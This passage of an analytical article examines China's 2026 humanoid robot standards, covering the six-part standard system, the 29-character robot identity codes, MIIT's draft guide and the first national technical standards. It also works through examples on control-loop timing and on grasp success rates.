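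Cheung predicted that robots made in China would have to use cryptography that limits their ability to work with foreign systems and might give the authorities access. Xinhua reported on 2 December 2026 that the proposed ethics standard would require robots to encrypt any biometric data they store, such as faces or fingerprints. Privacy rules commonly require this, and Xinhua's report does not mention Chinese algorithms or access for the authorities.

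A requirement to use Chinese ciphers would also do less to cut robots off from foreign technology than Cheung implies. MERICS found that China's humanoid industry depends on Nvidia's chips and software, so a standard that excluded them would hurt the committee's own members. A cipher requirement need not exclude them, because China's commercial ciphers are public and can run as software on ordinary processors. But a robot would have difficulty exchanging encrypted data with a foreign system that did not support those ciphers. MIIT has not yet published drafts of the mandatory standards. They would support Cheung's prediction if they required Chinese ciphers and count against it if they accepted any strong encryption.

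## The six-part system of February 2026

The humanoid committee released its standard system in Beijing on 28 February 2026, at HEIS, its first annual meeting. CCTV reported that government, industry, research institutes and investors took part. Robotics and Automation News reported more than 120 attendees, but it probably confused them with the roughly 120 organisations that helped develop the system. The committee also published a list of priority standards and two initiatives, one on identity management for robots and one on the industry's safe development. *China introduces a standard framework for humanoid and embodied intelligence* (Yang and Guo, 2026) also mentions a roundtable on speeding up the industry's growth.

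### What the speakers wanted from standards

Wang Xingxing of Unitree showed a video of robots assembling parts in a factory. He said the company wanted humanoids to do jobs with many steps, and that robots could not do real work without industry-wide standards, the Global Times reported. Long jobs are hard because a robot that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. A factory planning such a job has to know how often each step fails, and it can't rely on the makers' figures if each maker measures failure differently.

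Peng Zhihui of AgiBot saw the lack of standardised touch-sensor technology as the bottleneck. He had studied a large number of industrial jobs and found that nearly 80% of the steps that people do well and conventional automation does badly depend heavily on touch. Some touch sensors measure an electrical change under pressure, while others use a tiny camera to film a soft skin from the inside. A model trained on one kind of signal can't simply be used with the other. But if the committee chose one design now, it could easily choose the wrong one. It would be safer to standardise the sensor's output, such as the force at each point on a fingertip, and let companies compete over how to measure it.

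Zhao Tongyang, the founder of the robot maker EngineAI, said that a carmaker can choose among dozens or even hundreds of established suppliers for each part, while a humanoid maker has only a few. He also said that a humanoid robot stays competitive for one or two years at most, which makes it difficult for either the maker or its suppliers to reach mass production. This is a good reason to standardise parts, since a supplier could keep selling the same joint after the robot it was designed for is obsolete. But a recommended national standard can take 18 months to draft, and by then the robots that the drafters had in mind may be off the market.

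Liang Liang, the committee's secretary-general, promised a fast track for urgent standards and a way to update them regularly. According to Robotics and Automation News, he wanted the committee to finish each standard within six months, starting with key components, data and models.

The speakers disagreed about how far the industry had come. MIIT's vice-minister had said a month earlier that the industry regarded 2025 as the first year of mass production. Xiong Youjun, who runs the Beijing innovation centre, thought that year might be 2026, and said that many humanoids were still samples just out of the laboratory. Zhao thought mass production was still far away. Xinhua's *China's first national standard system for humanoid robotics* (2026) cites experts who expected the system to speed up development and lower production costs. The system is only a plan, so any such gains will have to come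 from the standards that follow it.

### The six headings

Little of the system's text has appeared in the press. CCTV's report gives one sentence to each of the six parts. Xinhua and *China Releases Its First Humanoid Robot Standard System* (Tang, 2026) give much the same sentences in English, so all three probably worked from one summary by the committee. They don't list the topics within each part, as the 2024 guide to AI standards does for its own parts. The committee has more detailed documents. Yin Chengxin of the secretariat told China Electronics News in August that the committee had drawn up an overall structure, a construction guide, a layout plan and a list of projects.

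The summary names these subjects:

| Part | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Basic commonality (基础共性) | General and guiding rules for the whole field |
| Brain-like and intelligent computing (类脑与智算) | Brain and cerebellum models, AI computing, the whole life of data, the training and deployment of models |
| Limbs and components (肢体与部组件) | Torsos, arms, legs and feet, dexterous hands, and modules for actuation, sensing and communication |
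| Complete machines and systems (整机与系统) | Complete machines, system software, coordination between hardware and software |
| Applications (应用) | Development, operation and maintenance in particular settings |
| Safety and ethics (安全伦理) | Safety and compliance throughout the life of the technology |

The ministry's 2024 plan for the committee had five parts. It grouped key technologies with complete machines and mentioned ethics only as a subject for preliminary research. The February system has a separate part for AI and adds ethics to the title of the safety part. The new AI part fits Wang Xingxing's 2025 complaint that the AI lagged behind the hardware.

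In November 2026 the Beijing Daily introduced readers to the October national standards by describing a robot that takes a cup of water from a table, walks two metres and hands it to a seated person. If that person lived in a care home, all six parts of the February system would apply, so the task can show how the parts differ. The committee has not published requirements for this task, so the details below are only examples of what standards in each part could cover.

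### Basic commonality

Standards in this part define the terms and categories that the other standards use. Even "hand over" needs a definition. If a robot hands someone a cup of water, one maker might count the task as done when the robot's fingers open, and another only when the person is holding the cup and no water has spilled. The definition would also need to specify whether a handover counts if someone was steering the robot remotely.

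MIIT's August draft guide keeps the same six headings and gives some indication of what belongs under them. Xinhua's summary of the draft mentions a method for grading what humanoid robots can do, and rules for defining, coding and recognising a unique identity for each one. Both seem to fit best in this part, because they apply to any humanoid, whatever its job. The care home could use the grade to judge how much supervision a robot needs. If one of several identical robots dropped a cup, the staff and the maker could use the identity code to establish which one it was.

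Mistakes in this part take a lot of work to correct. For example, if the committee changed its definition of a successful handover, it would also have to revise every test that used the old one, and makers would have to repeat those tests.

### Brain-like and intelligent computing

Robotics and Automation News mistranslates the name of this part as "neuromorphic and intelligent computing". The term 类脑 ("brain-like") here refers to the brain and cerebellum models, and the official summary doesn't mention neuromorphic hardware. The mistake is understandable because Chinese engineers also use the term for neuromorphic chips, which are processors whose circuits imitate nerve cells, usually by sending one another short electrical pulses. The article accurately describes the part as covering data management and model training.

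SESEC's literal translation, "large and small brain", could also mislead readers, because 小脑 ("small brain") is the ordinary Chinese word for the cerebellum. The terms describe what the two kinds of model do, not their size.

In the care home, the brain would have to interpret a request for water, find the right cup, detect that the resident is sitting, and plan the steps. The cerebellum would turn the plan into joint movements and keep the robot balanced as it walked. The two models need an agreed way to exchange information, especially if they come from different companies. If the brain sent only the cup's position, the cerebellum would not have the information that the cup was full and had to stay level.

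Many robots can't yet cope with this sort of detail. In August 2026 China Electronics News reported that most still recognised an object and then carried out a preset movement, so a soft object or a slight slip could make them fail. The people it interviewed mostly blamed a shortage of data from robots handling real objects.

Gao Jiyang, the chief executive of Galaxea AI, told the newspaper that a person has spent about 120,000 waking hours dealing with the physical world by the age of 18, so a million hours of robot data is equivalent to the experience of roughly eight 18-year-olds. Some companies have set up joint ventures with local governments to collect about that much. Combining their collections would help, but each recording would need the details of body, action, task and scene that *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* calls for.

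The summary also covers deployment, which means getting a trained model to run on a working robot. Large models need a lot of computing power, so a maker might run the brain on a remote server. If the wireless network failed while the robot was holding out the cup, the robot would need enough computing power on board to stay upright and keep its grip. A deployment standard could specify which functions must keep working without a connection.

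One existing standard, the benchmark method from MIIT's AI committee, fits well under this heading. According to the Economic Information Daily, it applies to tests of embodied AI in simulation and in the real world, and covers how to set up the environment, build a task library, run the test and calculate scores.

Data may be too large a subject for this part. The committee's first six working groups each matched one of the system's six parts, but Yin said they did not cover the whole data life cycle. The seventh group is meant to fill that gap.

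### Limbs and components

This part is meant to make robots modular, so that a maker can buy a hand, an arm or a sensor and fit it without redesigning the robot. Yin told China Electronics News that component makers urgently needed common performance tests as well as common interfaces. Two of the five industry standards that MIIT published in November 2026, those on joints and dexterous hands, clearly belong here.

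The hand has to grip the cup firmly enough to keep it from slipping, but not so firmly that it crushes a paper one. During the handover, it also has to detect that the resident has started to pull. If the care home's supplier wanted to replace the hand with a cheaper one, an interface standard could ensure that the new hand fitted the wrist, ran on the same voltage and accepted the same commands. A performance standard would let the supplier check beforehand that the cheaper hand could detect an equally light pull.

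Common mountings, connectors and signals for humanoid robots seem achievable fairly soon. Fully interchangeable arms are much less likely, because an arm's length and weight affect how the whole robot balances, and the cerebellum may need retraining after a change. Robotics and Automation News is probably too optimistic in expecting an actuator (a motor unit that moves a joint) from one supplier to fit "seamlessly" into another company's robot, as standardised parts do in the car industry. Carmakers share tyre sizes, bolts and plugs, but a door from one brand doesn't fit a car from another. In the Beijing Daily, E Lei of the Beijing innovation centre more modestly compared standards to the common screw holes in cars.

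### Complete machines and systems

A robot made entirely of good parts can still spill the water it is carrying. When the hand senses a slip, the system software has to signal the arm and legs quickly enough for them to slow down. A late signal could make the robot fail even if the hand and legs had each passed their own tests. Standards for complete machines address faults like this, which tests of the separate parts can't reveal.

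They could also deal with differences between robots of the same model. Chen Jianyu, the founder of the humanoid maker Robotera, told the HEIS meeting about a batch in which a few robots walked badly. After a long search, the company found that a worker had glued some of the motors poorly during assembly. Chen added that other faults appear unexpectedly, and only after long use. He recommended making improvements quickly and keeping a record of mistakes, like the notebooks in which Chinese pupils collect the questions they got wrong. A care home that buys ten robots after seeing another of the same model demonstrated might find that some of them don't work as well. To reduce that risk, a standard could require makers to test a sample from each batch, or to run a robot for a set number of hours before they sell the model.

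The official summary says this part covers the integration of hardware and software in humanoid robots and embodied AI. Robotics and Automation News describes it more broadly, as a way to make one company's robot work with another company's systems, which may be one result. Yin similarly said that makers of complete robots want standards for integrated hardware and software, safety certification and modular assembly, all of which would make a robot easier to develop.

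### Applications

The same robot might need different standards in a factory and in a care home. In a factory, it could hand a part to a trained worker who expects it, in a spot marked on the floor. A care home resident might be half asleep, have weak hands, or have trouble swallowing, and the robot should ask a nurse before bringing water to someone who has trouble swallowing. A standard for care homes could cover these matters, along with how staff clean the robot's hands between residents, how often a technician checks its sensors, and who takes over when it gets stuck. Developers would also have to test the robot with people who resemble its future users.

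The ministry's 2024 plan listed seven areas for application standards: manufacturing, logistics, security patrols, disaster rescue, hazardous work, services and entertainment, and care at home. The committee is prioritising some of these over others. Jiang Lei of the Shanghai innovation centre said the places to start are semi-structured industrial settings, the sorting of mixed goods, and inspection and security. In a semi-structured setting, the layout stays much the same but objects and people move around. He said ordinary households will have to wait until data, computing power, models, dexterous hands and electronic skin improve.

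The standards proposed so far follow that order. The application standards that Science and Technology Daily reported in July 2026 were for electrical substations and home appliance factories. Xinhua's summary of the August draft guide also gives an industrial example, on how well humanoid robots handle manufacturing tasks and adapt to the factory. This order is sensible if the aim is to get robots working soon, since a factory is easier to control than a home and its staff can be trained. It also means standards for the people who are easiest to hurt will probably come late, unless the safety standards cover them.

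### Safety and ethics

Liang gave homes as the main reason for including safety and ethics. Robots will be close to their users for long periods there, he told the Global Times, so safety will come first, and large-scale use will inevitably raise social and ethical problems. He named four areas for the standards, and the committee's safety working group, which the state testing laboratory CEPREI co-leads, uses nearly the same four. In the care home they would cover questions like these:

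- **Physical safety:** whether the hand could pinch the resident's fingers, or the robot could fall on someone.
- **Network and data security:** whether an outsider could watch residents through the robot's cameras or take control of it.
- **Safe behaviour:** whether the robot stops if the resident turns away, or if the water is too hot.
- **Ethics and social governance:** whether the resident has agreed to be served by a robot, and whether the home is using it to leave people alone for longer.

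Robotics and Automation News reports that the system has "provisions" for battery management, hardware reliability, autonomous decisions and human intervention. Since the system sets no technical requirements, these provisions can only be subjects for later standards.

According to the official summary, safety and ethics apply throughout the technology's life, and Yin listed the stages as development, training, deployment, operation, maintenance and retirement. In practice, one safety rule will often depend on all the other parts. Suppose a standard required the robot to hold the cup until the resident had a firm grip. The drafters would need to define a firm grip. The hand would need sensors that could detect one, the model would have to be trained to interpret their signal, and the system software would have to deliver it in time. The care home would have to keep the sensors clean. A hand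 maker that followed only the standards for hands might leave out the sensors, and safety testers could then only reject the finished robot.

Treating safety as a layer across the system therefore makes sense, but each working group might leave safety to the safety group, which can't know every component as well as the people who design it. The groups would have to check one another's drafts, and the published descriptions don't explain how they will.

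Testing also applies across the system but has no part of its own. The 2024 plan had listed simulation and testing among its most urgent subjects. Under the February headings, tests for hands presumably go with limbs and components, tests for models with brain-like computing, and tests for whole robots with complete machines. The six official descriptions also do not mention open-source technology, although Liang promised standards for it. But the August draft guide calls for standards on open hardware descriptions, the governance of open-source communities, data sharing and the certification of compatibility, according to an editorial by Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet.

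### The list of 52 priority standards

Alongside the system, the committee released a list of the standards it wanted first, but the reports on the meeting do not reproduce it. CCTV and China Daily call it a list of key projects and give no number or titles. The figure of 52 standards comes from SESEC, which describes them as priorities for urgent development in areas such as safety protocols, data benchmarks and multimodal perception.

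Safety protocols fit fairly clearly under safety and ethics, and data benchmarks under brain-like computing. Multimodal perception is harder to place because two working groups could reasonably claim it. To find the cup and then feel it slip, a robot needs cameras and touch sensors, which count as components, and a model that combines their signals, which counts as part of the brain.

In the heading of its table of related projects, SESEC attributes the selection to TC28, the national committee for information technology standards, and its AI subcommittee, SC42. Most of the projects belong to SC42, so the table shouldn't be read as an extract from the list of 52. The humanoid committee is responsible for only one, a specification for managing humanoid robots throughout their life cycle. That makes it the most likely known candidate for the list, although SESEC doesn't identify it as one.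 The table lists it as being in preliminary research, but the Economic Information Daily had reported its publication by 1 June, so at least one project moved as quickly as Liang had hoped.

Most of the 52 standards have taken longer. The five industry standards of November 2026 came out eight and a half months after the meeting. Even if the list of 52 included all five and the specification for managing robots throughout their lives, 46 would still have been outstanding. The five match the priorities Liang set in February. Those on joints and dexterous hands cover key components, and those on training grounds and training data support the models. The fifth, on grades of intelligence, most likely falls under basic commonality. None of the five is mainly about complete machines, applications or safety.

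## Robot identity codes and the draft national guide, March to August 2026

The humanoid committee moved fastest on identity codes. At the HEIS meeting in February, it released a cooperation initiative to build an identity management mechanism for humanoid robots, 环球网 reported. Three months later it launched a national register, the Humanoid Full Lifecycle Management Service Platform, and a specification for managing humanoid robots from production to scrapping. Trivium China's *Humanoid robots get ID cards* (2026) dates the launch to 22 May, though the Beijing Municipal Government didn't publish its English account until 10 June.

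A pilot in Hubei province came first. *Humanoid robots in China's Hubei to get life-cycle tracing ID numbers* (Chen and Liu, 2026) reported that an innovation centre in Wuhan had finished coding tests for a first group of local companies by 11 May. Chinese reports credit the committee with launching the national platform. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* credits the Hubei centre, probably because of this pilot.

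### What the code contains

A robot gets its code as it leaves the factory, according to TechNode's *China launches first humanoid robot lifecycle management platform in Beijing* (2026). The code has 29 characters, 11 more than a Chinese citizen's identity number:

| Characters | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country |
| 3–6 | Company |
| 7–12 | Product model |
| 13–29 | Serial number of the individual robot |

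Sources disagree about what the first two characters of the code represent. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) describes them as the place of origin, but Chen and Liu describe them as the nationality of the brand. A German company's robot assembled in Suzhou would get a different code under each reading. It is also unclear which robots the scheme covers. Jiang, in *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID*, says it covers only two-legged machines, which would exclude wheeled humanoids.

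The 29-character code works like a car's number plate, which leads to a record kept elsewhere. It is too short to hold the hardware specifications and software training history that The Next Web says it captures. In the Hubei pilot, the fixed part of the record covers the maker, the hardware, the level of intelligence and the factory filing. The changing part covers repairs, the settings where the robot has worked, joint wear, battery condition and the accuracy of its movements. The centre's chief operating officer, Liu Chuanhou, said the platform could show some of these readings in real time, so the robots presumably have to stay connected to it.

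The specification also sets duties for each stage of a robot's life. These come from Xinhua's Chinese report and from Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026):

- **Production:** the maker controls quality throughout and gives each complete machine a unique code that nobody can change.
- **Sale:** every robot sold or used in China needs an entry in the product information system.
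- **Repair:** a service company needs authorisation from the "managing party" to replace a key part. It must then link the code to the robot again and retest it.
- **Defects:** a maker that discovers a common defect must recall the product.
- **Recycling:** someone must first erase the robot's data and remove all its links to accounts and systems. Nobody may refurbish and resell a scrapped robot.

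The repair rule is reasonable because a record that still listed a replaced arm would mislead anyone investigating a fall. But Xinhua does not identify the managing party. If it is the manufacturer, independent workshops would need permission from a company that may also sell repairs.

The effect of the ban on reselling scrapped robots depends on who decides that a robot is scrap. If humanoids go out of date as quickly as Zhao Tongyang expects, many first owners will want to get rid of machines that still work.

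### Recalls, accidents and resale

A register could help a maker recall robots with a fault like Robotera's badly glued motors. The code helps identify the affected robots only if the maker recorded which motors went into each one, and it helps find who has them now only if someone updated the record each time a robot changed hands.

A register could also make the committee's planned accident database more useful by showing how many robots of each model are in use, provided that owners report when they retire a robot. The committee could then compare injury rates across models. If one model caused ten injuries with 5,000 robots in use and another caused two with 200 in use, the second would have five times the injury rate.

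Liu argued that a buyer could check a used robot's performance and service history without retesting it. The Next Web suggests that a clean record could become a sign of quality. It would be most useful when the maker is little known and buyers have no reputation to go by.

The committee's main argument for the scheme concerns liability. Its chairman, Xie Shaofeng, said that after an accident it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a product defect without a trustworthy chain of data recorded at the time. The code is only the start of such a chain, because it identifies the robot's body, but much of the robot's behaviour comes from software that other companies supply and update.

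Three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, 陈, 原 and 李 (2026), write that the model company may not know what movements the robot makes, the manufacturer may be unable to explain a model update, and the customer may have changed the robot's permissions. If their records of versions, permissions and actions don't match, a contract that divides responsibility among them won't be enough to establish what happened. Suppose a hospital robot hits a visitor the morning after a model update, and the hospital had raised the robot's speed limit the week before. An investigator would need both changes, with their times, in the same record as the robot's movements. The investigator would also need to know that nobody had edited the logs, since the manufacturer may be supplying them.

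The code doesn't identify who was in charge of the robot either. Police in Macau took away a humanoid in March 2026 after it startled passers-by, according to Guangming Daily. The officers could have learned who made the robot by scanning a code, but they would probably have been more interested in who was operating it. To find that out, they would have needed an up-to-date record of its owner.

### Who can see the records

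Anyone with a phone can scan a robot's code and see its manufacturer, model and production date, according to Guangming Daily. Liu expected used-robot buyers to see service records as well, and the platform's operators can see the live readings. The Beijing Municipal Government said the platform would give the authorities the technical means to regulate more precisely, so officials presumably have access to at least some of the data.

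The committee has not publicly explained who may see the live data, how long the platform keeps it, or whether an owner can refuse to share it. The main concern for factories is trade secrets, while a log of when a household robot worked could reveal when people were home.

The committee also plans standards for electronic geofencing, which uses software to limit where a machine can operate. A robot can compare its position with a map stored on board, so geofencing does not require sending its location to the platform. Whether robots send their location will depend on how the committee writes the standard.

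### Is registration voluntary?

The strict rule of "no code, no market access" that Xinhua reported is better understood as what the committee wanted than as the law in mid-2026. Guangming Daily reported that only an association standard existed so far, and that mandatory national standards and industry standards were still in development. Association standards are voluntary, so the specification could not by itself keep an unregistered robot off the market. Chen and Liu also wrote that official numbering would begin only after the relevant national standards came out.

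More than 30 leading makers signed agreements to use the scheme, as did cities including Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu and Ningbo. Cities that buy or subsidise robots can require them to have a code, which gave companies another reason to join.

By the end of May the platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots, covering over 200 models from more than 100 companies. It had been open for little more than a week, so makers must have entered many existing robots in bulk. Unitree had connected all its machines, according to Xinhua.

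China Electronics News was still reporting 28,000 registered robots in mid-August. Yicai put Chinese shipments in the first half of 2026 at more than 40,000. Adding the roughly 14,400 shipped in 2025 gives about 54,000 robots, of which the register would cover around half. The true share could be higher, because the August figure may have been out of date. However, the number of models also suggests that the register is incomplete, since MIIT counted more than 400 models in July.

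### The November draft rules for all robots

On 5 November 2026 MIIT published draft interim measures that would make identification codes compulsory for robots of every kind, including industrial arms and service robots. It invited comments until 5 December. The draft cites GB/T 48541-2026, a recommended national standard for such codes. As the technology site IThome points out, this would make the standard binding in practice.

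A report carried by 中财网 gives the main requirements. A maker would have to put a code on each robot before it left the factory, in at least three forms: digitally stored, human-readable and machine-readable. The code would have to last the robot's whole life, and the maker would have to file it within 20 working days.

MIIT would also limit how many codes a maker could request in a year, generally to three times its output in the previous year. A company that made 1,000 robots in 2026 could get 3,000 codes for 2027, and would have to submit evidence of its production to get more. The limit would discourage companies from hoarding codes, but humanoid makers would reach it more often than most robot makers. By one estimate, China's humanoid output grew by more than 650% in 2025, and a company growing that fast from 1,000 robots would need more than 7,500 codes the next year.

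It isn't clear what would happen to the 29-character codes. The new code also has four parts, but they are the manufacturer, a product description, a sequence number and "other codes". It has no separate part for the country. The national robot committee is responsible for the new standard, while the humanoid committee led the work on the old scheme. Makers would file their own serial numbers for robots sold before the measures take effect. MIIT could accept the 29-character codes as those serial numbers, or humanoid makers might have to keep two sets of numbers for a while.

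### Standards Week in Shaoxing

From 14 to 17 July, the humanoid committee held a "Standards Week" in Shaoxing, Zhejiang province, alongside its annual plenary session. Hundreds of people attended, according to *Nation sets standards to propel humanoid robot industry toward mass production* (Ma, 2026). Ke Jixin, a vice-minister at MIIT, told them that the industry was moving from single prototypes and stage shows to batch deliveries, and that standards must be put into practice.

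Yin Chengxin of the committee's secretariat told Yang how the committee hoped to get companies to use its standards. It would train large and small companies separately, with worked examples for the small ones. It would also offer test templates and software that turn a standard's clauses into practical steps, and collect complaints about clauses that don't work. This help would matter most to small makers, many of which have no standards specialists.

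That week, the committee set up its seventh working group, on data, and presented its research on a framework for safety standards. The data group covers how companies collect, manage and use data. Its standards could stay relevant longer than some of the committee's others. Wang He, the founder of the robot company Galbot, argued in Shaoxing for a single model that would serve as both brain and cerebellum. If companies adopted that design, they would have little use for a standard on how the two exchange information, but they would still need recordings to train the combined model.

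### Substations and appliance factories

MIIT's mid-2026 proposals for industry standards mostly covered specific jobs and services. Science and Technology Daily reported that the proposal for electrical substations would define terms, set technical specifications in eight areas and set rules for managing the robots throughout their deployment. Its purpose is to get humanoids to inspection points that wheeled robots can't reach. Fixed cameras or drones might cover some of those points more cheaply, so the most useful tests for a power company would measure inspection quality, which it could use to compare humanoids with the alternatives.

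The proposal for home appliance factories would set out indicators of how well a humanoid performs and methods for evaluating them, and could serve as a model for other industries. Many Chinese appliance makers already have humanoids in their plants, so the drafters can check the indicators against real production.

The other proposals covered systems for connecting humanoid robots to each other, automatic battery swapping, and after-sales service. Battery swapping may be the most useful of these for factories, because a robot that changes its own battery can work through a night shift. A common battery design would also let a factory keep one stock of batteries for robots from several makers.

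### The draft guide of August

On 25 August MIIT opened a draft guide to a national standard system for the humanoid robot industry for public comment. It has the same six parts as the February system, as Xinhua's Chinese report shows, but differs in other ways:

| | February system | Draft guide |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | The humanoid committee | MIIT |
| Subject in the title | Humanoid robots and embodied AI | The humanoid robot industry |
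| Planned standards | A list of 52 priorities | At least 100 key standards by 2028 |
| Target for adoption | None announced | More than 200 companies |
| Status | Released 28 February 2026 | Draft; comments closed 23 September 2026 |

The plan carries more authority under the ministry's name than it would under the committee's, though any national standards would still need SAC's approval. SAC helped issue the 2024 guide to AI standards, but Xinhua attributes the humanoid draft to MIIT alone.

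The target of 100 standards is demanding but possible. If October's six national standards and November's five industry standards count towards it, 89 remain, or between three and four a month until the end of 2028. A recommended national standard takes 18 months, so projects that start after mid-2027 would probably miss the deadline. But MIIT counted more than 100 humanoid standards already in development or preliminary research in China and abroad, so much of the work has begun.

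The target of 200 companies is weaker. China has about 140 makers of complete humanoids, so reaching 200 would require counting parts suppliers or customers. MIIT would also count companies that promote and apply the standards, not robots that pass the tests.

Within the six parts, MIIT singled out capability grading, identity codes, factory work, and ethics and social impact. A common grading method would help buyers who now face competing schemes from Shanghai and Beijing. The item on identity codes overlaps with existing work. The humanoid committee had issued its 29-character code in May, and the national robot committee had been working on a code for all robots since January. The factory item fits a programme that MIIT and the state assets regulator started in June to put humanoids into regular use. Social-impact assessment is the least developed of the four. An assessment for a warehouse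 might estimate how many jobs the robots would replace, but Xinhua does not report who would carry out assessments or what would follow from a bad result.

MIIT's definition of a humanoid robot doesn't bind anyone, because it is part of a guide. A maker could go on calling a remote-controlled machine a humanoid robot unless a law or a mandatory standard adopted the definition. Yicai therefore went too far when, in an editorial supporting the draft, it praised the definition for stopping companies from using the label as they pleased.

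MIIT does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026, more than two months after comments closed. This did not delay the national standards of October or the industry standards of November.

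## The first six national standards, October 2026

On 15 October 2026, three weeks after comments closed on MIIT's draft guide, the market regulator confirmed that it had approved China's first national standards for humanoid robots. Announcement No. 43 of 2026 covers six recommended standards, according to Gasgoo. Five form the series GB/T 48317, *Technical Requirements for Humanoid Robots*. The sixth is a specification for the platforms companies use to test humanoids in simulation.

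| Standard | Subject | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GB/T 48317.1 | General rules | Terms, the make-up of the robot's body, overall architecture |
| GB/T 48317.2 | Environmental perception | How well the robot senses its surroundings |
| GB/T 48317.3 | Decision-making and planning | How it interprets information and plans a task |
| GB/T 48317.4 | Motion control | How it walks, balances and moves its joints |
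| GB/T 48317.5 | Task operation | Whether it gets the job done |
| Simulation specification | Test platforms | The platform's architecture and the test methods |

The last two parts of the series cover motion control and task operation. According to the Economic Information Daily, motion control concerns how a robot carries out a movement, while task operation concerns whether it completes the work. For example, a robot could walk smoothly to a table but fail at its task by knocking over the cup.

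### Who drafted them

The series is older than the February system, and the national robot committee, rather than the humanoid committee, manages it. Dobot, a Shenzhen company best known for robot arms that work beside people, helped the Beijing innovation centre with the part on motion control and helped UBTech with the part on task operation.

Unitree, UBTech, Xiaomi's robot company, the Pujiang National Laboratory and Daimon Robotics, which makes camera-based touch sensors, worked on the perception standard. Gasgoo credits Daimon with all six standards in its headline but names only this one in the article. The Jianghuai laboratory in Anhui seems to have worked on all six, along with local universities and companies, according to an AI-generated article on the financial site JRJ.

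The decision-making standard does not adopt an international one because no similar standard existed abroad, according to a note the Beijing Daily found in the standard's public description.

### The reported figures

Most of the figures reported in the press come from the Beijing Daily's interview with E Lei of the Beijing centre. The newspaper reproduces the standards' own "shall" or "should" for only three of these figures, and paraphrases most of the others as requirements.

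| Figure | Part | Shall or should |
|---|---|---|
| Robot updates its body state at least 200 times a second (200 Hz) | Motion control | Reported as a requirement |
| Robot computes whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds | Motion control | Shall |
| Each joint's control loop runs at least every millisecond | Motion control | Should |
| Top stable walking speed of at least 1 metre per second, unloaded, on flat ground | Probably motion control | Reported as a requirement |
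| Speed of at most 0.5 metres per second near people | Probably motion control | Reported as a suggestion, but also as a "red line" |
| At least 90% success in one-armed grasps of rigid objects | Task operation | Reported as a requirement |
| At least 85% success in one-armed grasps of objects that deform or break easily | Task operation | Reported as a requirement |
| Robot moves loads of 15 kilograms or more to a set place | Task operation | Should |
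| At least 95% accuracy in extracting and combining information | Decision-making and planning | Reported as a requirement |

The newspaper is also unclear about whether a robot must meet both grasp rates or only one. It joins them with "or" in one paragraph and lists both in another.

A robot has to be able to walk at 1 metre per second, about the pace of an adult strolling, but should slow to half that near people, which cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. In a busy building, the lower speed will matter more. A 20-metre corridor takes 20 seconds at the higher speed and 40 seconds if there are people all along it. How often the robot has to slow down depends on what counts as "near", which the newspaper does not define.

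### How the three control loops fit together

The first three figures in the table describe three processes that run at different speeds inside a walking robot.

1. Sensors in the body, such as those that measure joint angles and tilt, give the computer a new picture of the robot's posture at least every 5 milliseconds.
2. At least every 20 milliseconds, the computer uses the latest picture to work out how the whole body should move, including where the next foot should land and what each joint should do to keep the robot upright.
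3. A small controller in each joint compares the joint's actual position with the one the computer asked for, and corrects the motor. Ideally it does this every millisecond.

A robot running exactly at these limits and walking at 1 metre per second would move 2 centimetres during each 20-millisecond cycle of the whole-body calculation. In that time, it would get four updates on its posture and run 20 cycles of joint control. The joint controllers closely follow the current plan until the next whole-body calculation replaces it.

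Each loop does something the others can't. If the robot's toe catches on a cable, the joint controllers can respond within about a millisecond, but only by pushing the leg harder towards its planned position, which might make the trip worse. Recovering usually takes a new plan, such as a quick extra step, and only the whole-body calculation can produce one.

The 20 milliseconds and the 1 millisecond are the intervals at which each loop repeats, although the Beijing Daily describes them as the delay between the robot's brain and its joints. The delay can be more than twice as long as the 20-millisecond interval. In the worst case, the toe catches just after a posture reading, so the next reading comes 5 milliseconds later. That reading arrives just after a whole-body calculation has started, so it isn't used until the next calculation starts 20 milliseconds later. The calculation takes 20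 milliseconds, and the joint receives the result a millisecond later. The total is 46 milliseconds, during which the robot travels 4.6 centimetres.

A simple model shows whether that is fast enough. A standing humanoid falls roughly like an upside-down pendulum, so a small lean grows by a factor of e^(t/τ) in time t. Here τ = √(h/g), where h is the height of the robot's centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a centre of mass 0.9 metres up, τ is about 0.3 seconds. An uncorrected lean grows by about 7% in 20 milliseconds and 16% in 46 milliseconds, which a robot can usually still correct. If the whole-body calculation ran only every 100 milliseconds, the worst-case delay would be 206 milliseconds and the lean would nearly double. The 20-millisecond limit therefore seems sensible for a two-legged robot and leaves some margin.

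The 200 Hz figure is harder to justify from balance alone. E Lei told the newspaper that below 200 Hz a humanoid basically can't move, or moves so awkwardly that it can't work. But at 100 Hz the worst-case delay would be only 5 milliseconds longer. Fast updates probably matter more when a robot runs, and when its foot hits the ground and forces change within a few milliseconds. For a slow robot on wheels, E Lei's claim is most likely too strong.

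### What a 90% success rate is worth

A robot that succeeds in 90% of its grasps can still fail often at long jobs, such as the factory work Unitree has in mind, because the chance of a mistake grows with every step. If a robot has to pick up five objects, and each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, it will pick up all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). For delicate objects, at 85% per attempt, the figure is 44%.

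The standards' figures for different steps also have to be multiplied to estimate how often a whole task succeeds. For example, a robot may have to interpret a request, combine it with what its cameras show, and grasp a cup. If the first two steps each succeed 95% of the time and the grasp succeeds 90% of the time, the robot ends up holding the right cup in about 81% of attempts, and it still has to carry the cup to someone. This estimate is rough because the 95% may refer to individual pieces of information rather than whole requests.

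Real results could be better than this for two reasons. First, failures often aren't independent. A robot that can't grasp transparent cups but manages everything else could work all day in a factory that has no transparent parts. Second, a robot can try again. If a failed grasp does no harm, one retry raises a 90% success rate to 99%, and the chance of picking up all five objects to 95%. Retrying works much better for steel bolts than for eggs, since a robot can't retry with an egg it has broken. The standard sets its lower rate for objects like eggs, where failure is likely to do more harm.

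Whether 90% is good enough depends on the job. For example, a planning template on the Beijing government's website gives a sample requirement of at least 99% for plugging in high-voltage test connectors at a battery factory. None of the reported grasping figures includes a time limit, so a robot that took a minute to grasp each object could still reach 90%.

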